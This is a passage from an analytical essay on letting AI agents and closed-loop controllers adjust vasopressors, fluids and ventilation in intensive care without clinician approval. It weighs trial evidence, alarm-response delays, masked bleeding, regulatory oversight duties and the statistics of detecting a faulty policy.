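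Most of the evidence that supervisors notice less comes from outside medicine. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the routine work that keeps people in practice, yet leaves them to take over when something goes wrong, which is often harder. In a later laboratory experiment, people used an expert system for a navigation task until the system failed. Those with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide what to do next. How well people kept track of the situation depended heavily on how much control they had while the system was working.

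Applying these findings to intensive care is an extrapolation, because monitors there sound alarms and a nurse is usually close by. But the same thing could plausibly happen with a vasopressor. A nurse who has turned up the noradrenaline six times in two hours knows that something is wrong, even if the monitor still shows a pressure of 70 mmHg. If a machine makes the six changes, the pressure looks just as good, but nobody has had to touch the pump. Baykuziyev, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure*, warn that using these drugs to hold a chosen pressure can conceal a shortage of circulating blood. A patient who is bleeding internally might therefore look stable for longer, unless someone noticed the rising dose on the screen.

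Loss of practice is harder to measure. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study of four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting adenomas and then used it in some colonoscopies but not others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 done without the software in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

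The study was observational, so other factors might explain its result. The two groups of patients differed in sex and in how many had sedation. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but they did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. Zhou also notes that there were too few procedures to compare each doctor with their own earlier record. Not everyone expects skills to decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another colonoscopy study, treats that study's results as reassuring.

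If the Polish doctors did lose skill, they lost it while using software that only pointed out suspicious spots and left the examination to them. The study therefore suggests that advisory systems can weaken skills too, but it doesn't show that autonomous ones weaken them more. A doctor who never sets a vasopressor dose would probably lose more skill than one who reviews a recommendation every hour, but this is a guess.

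Step 3 is true of large errors. Vasopressors act within minutes, and Baykuziyev and colleagues cite research linking even one minute of mean arterial pressure below 55 to 65 mmHg during surgery to a higher risk of complications. Frail patients are more likely to have such dips and to do badly afterwards, so the dips may not cause all of that risk. Smaller departures from the target may matter less, since most trials comparing higher and lower pressure targets have found no significant difference in deaths. But in the OPTPRESS trial (2025), which tested two targets in older patients with septic shock, significantly more patients died within 90 days under the higher target, so a modest, sustained excess may still do harm. The speed of harm is also a reason not to wait for approval, because a patient whose pressure really has fallen is harmed by every minute that a correct dose is delayed.

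The conclusion in step 4 therefore applies mainly to errors that a doctor would have caught. In the simulation by Festor and colleagues, doctors said they would stop 83% of grossly unsafe doses. If the pump does not wait for approval, each of those doses runs until someone notices, instead of being stopped before it reaches the patient. But if an agent orders 25 mL too much fluid every hour, a doctor would probably approve the dose anyway, so removing the approval step would hardly change how long that error lasts.

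### Holding a target and choosing a strategy

Most machines that already adjust treatment without approval have a much narrower job than the AI Clinician. A clinician chooses the target, and a closed-loop controller keeps the patient close to it. The simplest kind changes the dose in proportion to the error:

dose = baseline + gain × (target − measured pressure)

With a baseline of 0.10 µg/kg/min, a gain of 0.005 for each mmHg and a target of 70, a reading of 60 produces a dose of 0.15. If the pressure rises to 68, the dose falls to 0.11, and at 72 to 0.09. Baykuziyev and colleagues describe a microprocessor that used a rule of this type in 1977 to lower a patient's dangerously high blood pressure, taking a new reading every two seconds. Many modern controllers also account for how long the error has lasted and how fast it is changing.

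Automated ventilators follow the same principle. In the trial reported in *Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation*, the ventilator adjusted its settings with every breath to keep the carbon dioxide in the patient's breath and the oxygen in the blood within target ranges.

Because the controller keeps measuring blood pressure, it can correct many of its own mistakes. If a dose is too small, the pressure stays low and the controller adds more, so the error may last only a few minutes even if nobody is watching. This works only if the controller is well tuned. Lopez, Marrero Bermudez and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration*, tested ten versions of a controller for patients in shock from blood loss, using a laboratory rig that imitated the responses of pigs. Some versions overshot the target pressure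 and others never reached it. The researchers had tuned half to reach the target in 4 to 6 minutes and half to take 7 to 10, since a fast rise shortens the period of low pressure but is more likely to overshoot.

A controller also depends on its sensor. If a clot in the arterial line makes the blood pressure reading falsely low, the controller will keep adding vasopressor because it can't detect the patient's real response.

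An agent that chooses the treatment strategy lacks even this imperfect check. The AI Clinician learned from 90-day survival, not from blood pressure. If its policy gave some patients too much vasopressor and too little fluid, their blood pressure could still stay on target, and no reading in the next hour would show that the strategy was wrong. Measuring more often would not help, because the outcome that matters comes weeks later.

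RL can also do the narrower job. Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, let an RL agent control an infusion of the sedative propofol in 15 healthy volunteers at Stanford. The target was a bispectral index of either 40 or 60. A monitor computes this index from the brain's electrical activity on a scale from 0 to 100, and fully awake people score close to 100. The agent had learned on simulated patients, so it could try any dose during training without harming anyone, and its training data lacked the confounding found in hospital records. Its policy stayed fixed during the study.

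The agent kept the volunteers within five points of the target 60% to 87% of the time, depending on the person. When the researchers gave a volunteer a painful electrical stimulus to simulate surgery, the agent brought the index back under control. For eight volunteers, the target was raised from 40 to 60. The agent correctly stopped the propofol so that they would become more alert, but the index stayed low in five of them, apparently because they had fallen into natural sleep, which also lowers it. In one case the agent kept the infusion off for ten minutes, until a clinician told the volunteer to wake up and shook them by the shoulder.

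This was harmless because the agent responded to the misleading number by withholding the drug. A falsely high number would have made it give more. Propofol is also easier to add than to remove, since the agent can only stop the infusion and wait for the body to clear the drug. Moore and colleagues warned that their agent could not reliably handle a long loss of the sensor signal and would need to be part of a larger system. The study shows that RL can keep healthy people at a clinician's target for about an hour, but it did not test whether an agent can safely choose the target or the drug.

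### Trials of closed-loop control

Several randomized trials have compared closed-loop vasopressor controllers with staff who adjusted the pump by hand. Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, combined five of them, with 176 patients in total:

| Share of time | Change with closed-loop control (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
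|---|---|---|
| Within the target range | +33.9 | 20.4 to 47.5 |
| Below it | −18.2 | −29.0 to −7.5 |
| Above it | −10.0 | −22.0 to 2.1 |

Over two hours, these averages would mean about 41 more minutes in the target range and 22 fewer with low blood pressure. A difference this large is hard to dismiss, even though the trials were small and their results varied. One trial also automated fluid treatment, so the improvement cannot be attributed entirely to the vasopressor controller.

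The review describes the five trials as surgical, but it lists three of them as taking place in intensive care units. One of the three followed patients after major abdominal surgery, and another followed patients with severe brain injury. The third compared 20 patients on a controller after heart surgery with 17 whose nurses adjusted the noradrenaline, with a target of 65 to 75 mmHg over two hours. None of these trials resembles several days of septic shock. A sixth trial, from 2008, involved septic shock, but its controller had the easier task of weaning 39 patients off noradrenaline, and it did not report time in the target range.

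Patients did not clearly benefit from the steadier pressure. Major complications were less common with closed-loop control (risk ratio 0.73), but the confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 3.44, so the trials could have missed a large benefit or a large harm. Intensive care stays were not significantly shorter in any trial that reported them.

A much larger trial tested automated ventilation. In *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days*, Sinnige and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,201 patients in seven Dutch and Swiss intensive care units. In the first 28 days, patients on the automated ventilator had a median of 16.7 days alive and off the ventilator, compared with 16.3 for those whose staff followed a protocol. The difference was not statistically significant. According to *ACTiVE*, The Bottom Line's appraisal of the trial,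 mortality at 28 days was 37.2% with automation and 36.5% without.

Severe lack of oxygen was less common with the automated ventilator (16.0% of patients against 21.1%), and so were rescue treatments such as turning patients on their front (14.4% against 20.3%). These differences were no longer significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. The automation ran for a median of 96% of the hours it was supposed to, and clinicians could override its settings at any time. The Bottom Line concludes that the trial establishes the safety of automated ventilation and that it could reduce the workload of doctors and nurses. The trial did not measure workload, and fewer adjustments would not necessarily mean fewer interruptions. In a trial of 220 patients on ventilators after heart surgery, critical alarms were about as frequent with automated ventilation as with conventional ventilation.

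These results are encouraging for RL agents in one respect, because they suggest that machines can adjust treatment in critically ill patients for days without an obvious increase in deaths, at least when clinicians choose the targets and engineers design the rules by hand. The central worry about autonomy is that staff will be slow to notice the occasional failure, and the trials did not show whether this happened.

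### The case for greater autonomy

The strongest objection to requiring approval is that people may make a good system worse. Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued this in JAMA in August 2026. They write in the opening of their essay, available from Khosla Ventures as *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, that keeping humans in the loop to correct AI errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They expect AI alone to outperform AI-aided doctors in taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease.

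A doctor who overrules a more accurate system without specific information about the case will usually be wrong, as in the earlier example of 1,000 vasopressor decisions. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of the essay, cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that supports this. Working together improved results where people were better than the model, but adding a person made results worse where the model was better. In one comparison, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, against 76% for doctors who used it. The models in these studies are already out of date, and newer models are better, which if anything strengthens the argument.

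Some evidence from intensive care also supports letting a system act without approval. The doctors in Festor's simulation would also have stopped 29% of the safe doses. If an agent's doses were better than the doctors' own, many of those rejections would have harmed patients. Doctors also get tired and have other patients, while a controller can check blood pressure every few seconds all night. If the controller needs approval, it has to wait for a doctor to respond before it can change a dose.

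However, involving a doctor may do little to reduce a good system's accuracy, at least when the doctor has time to think. *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, from The Brighter Side of News, reports a trial with 70 American doctors in which AI alone scored 87%. Doctors scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% if they saw it second and 75% without it. The AI's lead over the doctors who used it was not statistically significant.

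Critics have also questioned what the tests measure. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that on complex reasoning tasks, AI alone can beat doctors who have access to the same AI, but notes that such tasks are narrower than clinical practice. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji cites a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics where AI support improved documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. The vasopressor trials have the same gap between better process and better outcomes.

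Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, calls the essay's argument too techno-optimistic because it neglects much of what doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatment. Even when the patient is unconscious and the question is a dose of noradrenaline, somebody has to decide what the treatment is for. The AI Clinician's reward did not reflect decisions like that of the man with the lung tumour, whose case Ji and colleagues described. Acting alone, the agent might have continued treatment he had refused.

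According to epocrates, two of the essay's four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. The American Medical Association also has an interest in the answer, and Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, reported that it published a framework the same week insisting that doctors remain central to patient care. Neither interest makes an argument wrong, and both matter less than whether the AI is consistently better at the task, because the case for removing the doctor depends on that. Closed-loop controllers have met this condition for controlling blood pressure over a few hours, but RL agents have not for choosing between fluid and vasopressor, because estimates from old records cannot establish that their choices are better.

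### Weighing speed against errors

Both sides of the argument fit into one comparison. Autonomy is worthwhile if

gain from faster routine adjustment > error rate × harm per hour × added hours to correction

Each side is an average per dose change. The added hours are the extra time a wrong dose affects the patient because nobody had to approve it, including the time to notice the error, act and undo the effect.

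As an invented example, suppose an agent changes vasopressor doses 1,000 times and 50 of the changes are unsafe. Without the wait for approval, each of the 950 sound changes spares a patient 15 minutes of low pressure, or about 238 hours in total. Suppose also that an hour on an unsafe dose does as much harm as two hours of low pressure. If approval were required, doctors would stop 83% of the unsafe doses, as in Festor's simulation, and the other 17% would reach patients either way. If each dose that doctors would have stopped instead runs for two hours, the added harm is equal to 50 × 0.83 × 2 × 2 = 166 hours of low pressure, so autonomy does more good than harm. If each dose takes three hours to correct, the added harm rises to 249 hours and autonomy does slightly more harm than good.

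| Unsafe changes per 1,000 | Wait for approval | Autonomy is better if staff correct unsafe doses within about |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 minutes | 2.9 hours |
| 50 | 5 minutes | 1 hour |
| 20 | 15 minutes | 7.4 hours |

The longer a hospital's doctors take to approve doses, the more it has to gain from letting the system act without approval. But staff who take 15 minutes to approve a dose may also take longer to notice a bad one, so a staff shortage can increase both the delay that autonomy removes and the delay in correcting the system's mistakes.

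The formula assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate, although ten minutes at a dangerously high pressure could cause a brain haemorrhage, while several hours slightly above the target might do no harm. It leaves out sound doses that doctors would have rejected, which would add to the gain if the agent's doses were better than theirs. It also leaves out loss of skill, which could gradually lengthen the time to correction, so a system that passed the test in its first month might fail it after a year.

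Researchers have measured only part of the balance between benefit and harm for any system. Closed-loop vasopressor trials have measured the added minutes of steady blood pressure, but not lives or organs saved, and the large ventilation trial found no clear benefit to patients. If the true benefit is small, even a low rate of serious errors could outweigh it, unless automation also frees staff for more useful work. Nobody has measured how often RL agents make errors at the intensive care bedside or how long those errors take to correct. An agent that chooses a strategy probably has a worse balance of benefit and harm than a controller that maintains a target, because its errors can last longer before they show up in any reading.

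### Legal duties of oversight

Neither the European Union nor the United States forbids a machine from changing a drug dose without a person's approval, and automated insulin pumps already do this in both places. The law instead regulates the device and how people supervise it.

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by an outside body. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (which the Act names), disregard or reverse its output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act does not require anyone to approve each dose, so an agent acting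 alone within limits could comply. Staff would then have to notice that something is wrong before they could use the stop button to correct it.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, including medical devices. Those laws already apply. One of them, the Medical Device Regulation, puts closed-loop systems in its highest risk class if their own measurements largely determine the treatment.

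American law distinguishes between software that advises and software that acts. It exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if health professionals can review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely mainly on them. An agent that controls a pump cannot qualify, so its manufacturer needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In its non-binding 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to consider whether users might trust the device too much, lose track of the patient's condition or lose their manual skills. It also asks them to plan what the device will do when it can't operate normally, for example after a sensor fails.

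According to epocrates, current rules assume that a human is supervising, so it is unclear who would be liable for a harmful dose that nobody had approved.

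## How long a wrong treatment can run in one patient

Whether a hospital should let an agent act without approval depends partly on how long a wrong dose would run before someone put it right. Correction time starts with the harmful dose and ends once six things have happened:

1. The dose produces a sign that staff can measure.
2. Someone notices the sign.
3. They suspect the agent.
4. They decide to override it.
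5. The dose changes.
6. The patient's body recovers.

In the stalled-feed example, the agent raises noradrenaline from 0.10 to 0.30 µg/kg/min because it still has an old pressure reading of 50 mmHg. Suppose it does so in one step, the true pressure climbs from 72 to 100, and the monitor's alarm sounds above 90. The correction might go like this:

| Step | Minutes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure passes the alarm limit | 5 | Drug label |
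| A nurse reaches the bedside | 3 | Study of a children's unit |
| The nurse suspects the agent | 10 | Assumed |
| A doctor agrees to override it | 5 | Assumed |
| The nurse lowers the dose | 1 | Assumed |
| The pressure settles again | 5 | Drug label |
| Total | 29 | |

Pfizer's label, *LEVOPHED (norepinephrine bitartrate) injection, for intravenous use*, gives five minutes as the time noradrenaline takes to reach a steady effect. The assumed steps make up more than half of the total. Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026) found in *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* that studies of these controllers often describe how staff take over from the machine without measuring how long it takes.

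The nurse would probably consider pain, agitation or a badly positioned pressure sensor before suspecting the agent. Checking the agent's screen would reveal the false 50 and might cut the ten minutes to one. But if the data were correct and the policy was wrong, the dose would be the only odd thing on the screen.

Turning down the pump may not end the error either, because the agent still has a reading of 50 and will raise the dose again at its next step unless staff pause it or repair the feed. Felippe and colleagues consider it acceptable for a controller to reuse its last reading during a very short gap, but hazardous during a long one. They also warn about sensor drift, which can lead a controller to hold a false pressure steady while the patient gets too much or too little of the drug.

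### From an alarm to the bedside

The three-minute figure in the table comes from *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, by Bonafide, Lin and colleagues. They filmed 40 patients in a children's hospital, half of them in intensive care with heart or lung failure. When a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door. The median in intensive care was 3.3 minutes, but a quarter of responses took more than 14.4 minutes. On an ordinary ward, the median was 9.8 minutes.

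These delays were partly understandable, because only 13% of the intensive care alarms for clinical conditions required any action. Only 6% of blood pressure alarms did, even though 84% of them were accurate. The researchers had also deliberately chosen patients with many alarms. Nurses responded more slowly when a patient's monitor had produced many alarms in the previous two hours that needed no action. That may be a sensible way to divide their time, but they can't tell from the sound of an alarm whether an agent's error caused it.

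Response times also depend heavily on which alarms researchers count. For *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) filmed ten infants in a Dutch intensive care unit with private rooms. A nurse was typically already in the room for about a third of critical alarms. For the rest, a nurse arrived within 90 seconds only 26% of the time, and the median time for those arrivals was 55 seconds. Many of the other alarms had probably stopped by themselves, since the typical low-oxygen alarm lasted ten seconds. Nurses were more likely to come if an alarm continued.

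*Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* reports average response times of 2 to 5 seconds in two intensive care units, but the analysis left out every response longer than 20 seconds. The rare long delays matter most for correction time. In *Patient Monitoring Alarms in an Intensive Care Unit*, the median alarm lasted 8 seconds, but one alarm of the most urgent kind lasted 7.9 hours. The researchers had discarded alarms longer than 8 hours as implausible.

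A nurse who responds to an alarm may still not find its cause. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* classed 61% of intensive care nurses' responses as ineffective before training and 53% afterwards. These included silencing an alarm or switching it off without investigating. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* points out that nurses caring for several patients can face simultaneous alarms. They may then have little choice but to leave some uninvestigated.

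### When the treatment hides the problem

An alarm helps only if the error pushes a measured value past its limit. Suppose a patient recovering from septic shock starts to bleed from a stomach ulcer. The agent's target is a MAP of 65 mmHg, it may give at most 0.50 µg/kg/min of noradrenaline, and the alarm sounds below 60. All the figures here are invented:

| Hours | Blood lost (mL) | Noradrenaline (µg/kg/min) | MAP (mmHg) | Urine (mL/h) | Lactate (mmol/L) |
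|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 65 | 50 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 300 | 0.14 | 65 | 45 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 600 | 0.20 | 65 | 30 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 900 | 0.30 | 65 | 15 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 0.50 | 57 | 5 | 4.8 |

The blood pressure alarm does not sound until the agent reaches its maximum dose. By then the patient has lost about a quarter of an average adult's blood. If the dose had stayed at 0.10, falling pressure would probably have set off the alarm within the first hour or two. The more closely a controller holds blood pressure to its target, the less clinicians can learn from the pressure about the patient's condition.

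Noradrenaline can do this because it narrows veins as well as arteries. Adda, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Norepinephrine potentiates the efficacy of volume expansion on mean systemic pressure*, call the result a "fluid-like" effect. The narrowed veins hold less blood in reserve, so more flows back to the heart, much as it would after an infusion, but the total volume of blood stays the same.

Bouchacourt, Riva and Grignola (2013), in *The increase of vasomotor tone avoids the ability of the dynamic preload*, demonstrated masking in 18 anaesthetized rabbits. They removed about 20% of each animal's blood and then gave phenylephrine, another vasopressor. They also measured pulse pressure variation, the change in pulse size with each ventilator breath. Doctors use it to judge whether a patient would benefit from more fluid, and a high value suggests that the patient would.

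| | Before bleeding | After bleeding | After bleeding, on phenylephrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP (mmHg) | 76 | 77 | 81 |
| Pulse pressure variation | 13% | 28% | 15% |
| Blood flow in the aorta (mL/min) | 71 | 53 | 39 |

The rabbits' own blood vessels had already kept blood pressure normal after the bleeding. The drug then returned pulse pressure variation almost to its starting value, while blood flow fell further. The drug itself caused part of that fall, since it also reduced flow in rabbits that had not bled. Noradrenaline also stimulates the heart, so flow may fall less. In animal experiments cited by the rabbit study, Nouira and colleagues found that noradrenaline increased blood flow during severe blood loss but also lowered pulse pressure variation, so both drugs weakened this warning sign.

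In the invented patient, the clearest early clue is the noradrenaline dose, which triples in three hours. Urine output falls and lactate rises, which Pfizer lists among the effects of giving the drug to patients who are short of blood or fluid. A doctor might also find cool, mottled skin or a slow capillary refill time, the time colour takes to return to a fingertip after it is pressed. Refill time does not simply follow blood pressure. In *Effect on capillary refill time of volume expansion*, doctors increased noradrenaline in 36 patients with septic shock, and blood pressure rose by at least 15% in 28 of them. Average refill time did not change in the patients whose refill time started below three seconds.

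Some familiar signs of bleeding are less reliable. Haemoglobin changes little at first, because the patient loses red cells and plasma together. Bleeding usually speeds up the heart, but noradrenaline can slow it by reflex. Worsening sepsis can also explain a rising vasopressor dose, rising lactate and falling urine output. A doctor who notices all three may conclude that the infection is getting worse and that the agent is responding correctly.

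The agent's first response may be right. *Does vasopressor therapy have an indication in hemorrhagic shock?* (Beloncle, Meziani and colleagues, 2013) describes a rat experiment in which noradrenaline given with saline improved survival after bleeding, although the highest dose increased deaths. A vasopressor can give staff time to look for the bleeding. The danger is that the agent will keep the pressure normal for hours, so no one has a reason to look.

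### Stopping a drug and removing fluid

Once staff decide to act, how long the effects continue depends mostly on the treatment. Noradrenaline has a half-life of about 2.4 minutes, so about 6% of the drug is left in the blood ten minutes after an infusion stops. Pfizer states that the drug's effect on blood pressure ends within one or two minutes. But stopping it suddenly can make blood pressure drop sharply, so staff normally reduce the dose in steps. Damage to fingers or kidneys can also remain after the drug has cleared.

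Starting a different vasopressor can take longer than changing the rate of one already running. *Predictors of haemodynamic instability during the changeover of norepinephrine infusion pumps* describes a unit that aimed for an initial flow above 2 mL an hour so that the drug would reach the patient sooner. If the tubing held 1 mL, the drug would take half an hour to reach the patient at 2 mL an hour. The circulation may then need time to settle. In *Low Dosing Norepinephrine Effects on Cerebral Oxygenation and Perfusion During Pediatric Shock*, 11 of 14 children were stable 30 minutes after starting noradrenaline, while the other three needed a higher dose and took 40 to 100 minutes.

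Sedatives vary more in how long their effects last after the infusion stops. Patients usually wake within minutes after a short propofol infusion ends, but some sedatives build up in the body over days of treatment and can keep a patient drowsy for many hours afterward.

Fluid is the hardest treatment to undo. Suppose an agent orders 250 mL an hour too much for four hours before staff stop the excess. The patient then has an extra litre. If diuretics remove 100 mL an hour more than the patient takes in, removing that litre takes another ten hours, so the patient carries excess fluid for fourteen hours in total. Some of the harm may last longer. Beloncle and colleagues cite a study of 102 severely injured patients in which fluid given during the first 24 hours was associated with worse lung function later, although the study could not show that the fluid was the cause.

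If an agent withholds fluid or a vasopressor that a patient needs, staff can start it immediately once they notice the error, but they cannot make up for the hours that the kidneys or brain have already spent with too little blood.

### What repeated checks add

Doctors who review a patient every hour have several chances to notice a wrong dose. In the simulation by Festor and colleagues, doctors stopped 83% of grossly unsafe doses. If every check had the same independent 83% chance of catching an error, catching it would take an average of 1 / 0.83, or about 1.2, checks.

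That is probably too optimistic, because an error that gets past the first check may be hard to see. Suppose doctors catch 83% at the first check, but only 20% of the remaining errors at each later one. The errors they miss at first then need another five checks on average, so the overall average is 1 + 0.17 × 5 = 1.85. The share still uncaught after six checks is 0.17 × 0.8⁵, or 5.6%. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a subtle error that doctors have a 5% chance of catching each time:

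| | 83% at every check | 83%, then 20% | 5% at every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncaught after 1 check | 17% | 17% | 95% |
| Uncaught after 2 | 2.9% | 13.6% | 90% |
| Uncaught after 3 | 0.5% | 10.9% | 86% |
| Uncaught after 6 | 0.002% | 5.6% | 74% |
| Average checks needed | 1.2 | 1.85 | 20 |

The doctors in the simulation judged each dose only once, so all the figures after the first check are assumptions, as is the 5%. If doctors check hourly, starting an hour after the dose begins, errors that take an average of 1.85 checks to catch last an average of 1.85 hours. But this average combines errors that doctors catch after one hour with errors that last six hours on average. A fluid error of 25 mL an hour that took 20 checks to catch would add half a litre.

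The catch rate can fall sharply even if doctors stay equally careful. Suppose that 84% of errors are easy, with a 95% chance of detection at each check, and 16% are hard, with a 20% chance. Together, these give the 83% detection rate at the first check. Three quarters of the errors left after that check are hard, so the second check catches only 39% of them all, and the third catches 22% of those still left.

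Members of one team are also likely to miss the same things because they read the same chart and may lack the same fact, so a second look at the same screen may not help much. Once a dose has run for an hour, everyone judges the next dose against it. The nurse may assume that the doctor has checked the dose, while the doctor assumes that the nurse would have called about a problem.

Later checks could also be more likely to catch the error than the first, because the harm may become more obvious or a doctor starting a new shift may examine the patient and ask why the noradrenaline dose has tripled. The 20% could therefore be too low for an error that causes worsening symptoms, but it is probably too high for one whose effects the agent's own treatment hides.

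### Delays in ordinary care

Clinicians working without an agent are also slow to correct mistakes. Felippe and colleagues report that clinicians typically take more than two minutes to respond after blood pressure falls too low. They cite observations that noradrenaline infusions are outside the target range about half the time.

Baykuziyev and colleagues reviewed the records of 3,623 patients on vasopressors, about 70% of them in operating rooms and the rest in intensive care. Mean arterial pressure was below 60 mmHg for 11.2% of the treatment time and above 80 mmHg for 40%. Over a full day, that would be 2.7 hours below 60 and 9.6 hours above 80. Some patients need a pressure above 80, but staff probably left many others on more vasopressor than they needed.

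The 2008 trial of weaning in septic shock supports this suspicion. Patients came off noradrenaline after a median of 28.5 hours when a controller reduced the dose, compared with 57.5 hours when doctors decided. The extra day on the drug may have done little harm, since Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues report no significant difference between the groups in days spent outside intensive care. But many people would call it delayed correction if a machine had continued a drug for a day longer than necessary.

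Clinicians can also be late to treat bleeding. In a simulated haemorrhage that Baykuziyev and colleagues describe, anaesthesia staff tended to give fluid only after large changes in the circulation. An automatic fluid controller started earlier and kept the circulation steadier.

The delay added by the agent is therefore the correction time with the agent minus the correction time in ordinary care. If a nurse working by hand would have taken 20 minutes to correct a similar overdose, the agent in the stalled-feed example, where correction took 29 minutes, added nine minutes. A fair comparison also has to include how large and how frequent the errors are.

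In the bleeding example, the agent's disadvantage could be much greater if a nurse adjusting the pump by hand would have called a doctor after the second or third increase. But a busy nurse might have kept raising the dose, and no trial has compared the agent with manual adjustment.

### Failures of devices already in use

Some of these failures have occurred in existing devices, but the reports contain little information about how long they last. Felippe and colleagues found two studies of closed-loop vasopressor systems in which communication with the infusion pump failed, which can delay or prevent a dose change. Another controller, which used an ordinary blood-pressure cuff, had to stop in 7 of 60 patients because the monitoring failed, mostly when shivering disturbed the readings.

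A controller that stops is easier to deal with than one that keeps running on bad data, provided someone notices it has stopped. If the connection fails and the pump keeps giving the last dose the controller set, staff may assume the dose is steady because the patient is stable, until the patient's needs change.

*Nurse Competence on Physiologic Monitors Use* cites a US Food and Drug Administration report of 566 alarm-related patient deaths, most often involving bedside monitors. Such deaths can happen when staff ignore or silence a genuine alarm. The total does not show how long each alarm went unanswered or how many patients would have survived if staff had responded promptly.

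None of these cases involved an RL agent, but this is not evidence that RL agents are safe, because no RL agent is known to have controlled a patient's treatment in intensive care.

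## How long a faulty policy can go unnoticed across patients

A nurse who lowers an excessive dose corrects the error for one patient. If the fault lies in the agent's policy, the next patient in the same clinical state will get the same dose, and so will similar patients in every other hospital that uses the software. Finding such a fault usually requires comparing large numbers of patients, because a policy can raise the death rate even when no individual death looks suspicious.

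Suppose an agent gives slightly too much fluid and mortality rises from 20% to 22%. In a unit that treats 500 such patients a year, 110 die instead of 100. Nobody can pick out the ten extra deaths, because all 110 patients were very ill. The total isn't suspicious either, since chance alone would produce at least 110 deaths in about one year out of seven.

Outcomes also arrive late. The AI Clinician was trained to maximize 90-day survival, and by then most patients have left intensive care, so the doctor who accepted a dose may never learn whether the patient survived. Because the sickest patients get the most treatment, severe illness seems to explain both a high dose and the death that follows it. The same confounding that distorts what an agent learns in training can also make its mistakes harder to notice once it is in use.

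Hospitals have been slow to discover even larger faults. They had widely adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff of possible sepsis, before independent researchers reported its poor performance. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, it detected only 33% of cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Reviewers can count missed sepsis cases from patient charts, but they can't tell from the charts which patients would have survived on a different dose.

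### How many patients it takes

To find out whether a policy increases deaths, a hospital has to compare patients treated under it with similar patients treated without it. The usual formula for the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a rise from 20% to 22%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3316 / 0.0004, or about 6,500 patients per group.

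If the unit with 500 patients a year treated half of them under the policy, it would need 26 years. The table shows how this changes with the size of the harm, when mortality without the policy is 20%:

| Mortality under the policy | Patients per group | Years in one unit | Extra deaths by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 25,600 | 102 | 256 |
| 22% | 6,500 | 26 | 130 |
| 25% | 1,090 | 4.4 | 55 |
| 30% | 290 | 1.2 | 29 |

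A less harmful policy can cause more deaths before anyone detects it, because the number of patients needed to detect the harm grows faster than the harm per patient shrinks. Twenty units could collect 13,000 patients between them in about 16 months, but 6,500 of those patients would still have been treated under the faulty policy, with the same 130 extra deaths. Even then, the study would have a one in five chance of missing the difference. The ventilator trial, with 1,201 patients, was less than a tenth of this size.

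For the same reason, a doctor who habitually gives a little too much fluid could do so for a whole career without anyone noticing. But doctors' habits differ, so some of their errors cancel out across a hospital, while an agent's error goes in the same direction for every patient. Once someone finds the fault, the agent is easier to correct, because a hospital can change the agent's policy in a day but would struggle to change the habits of fifty doctors.

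### Whether doctors learn from outcomes

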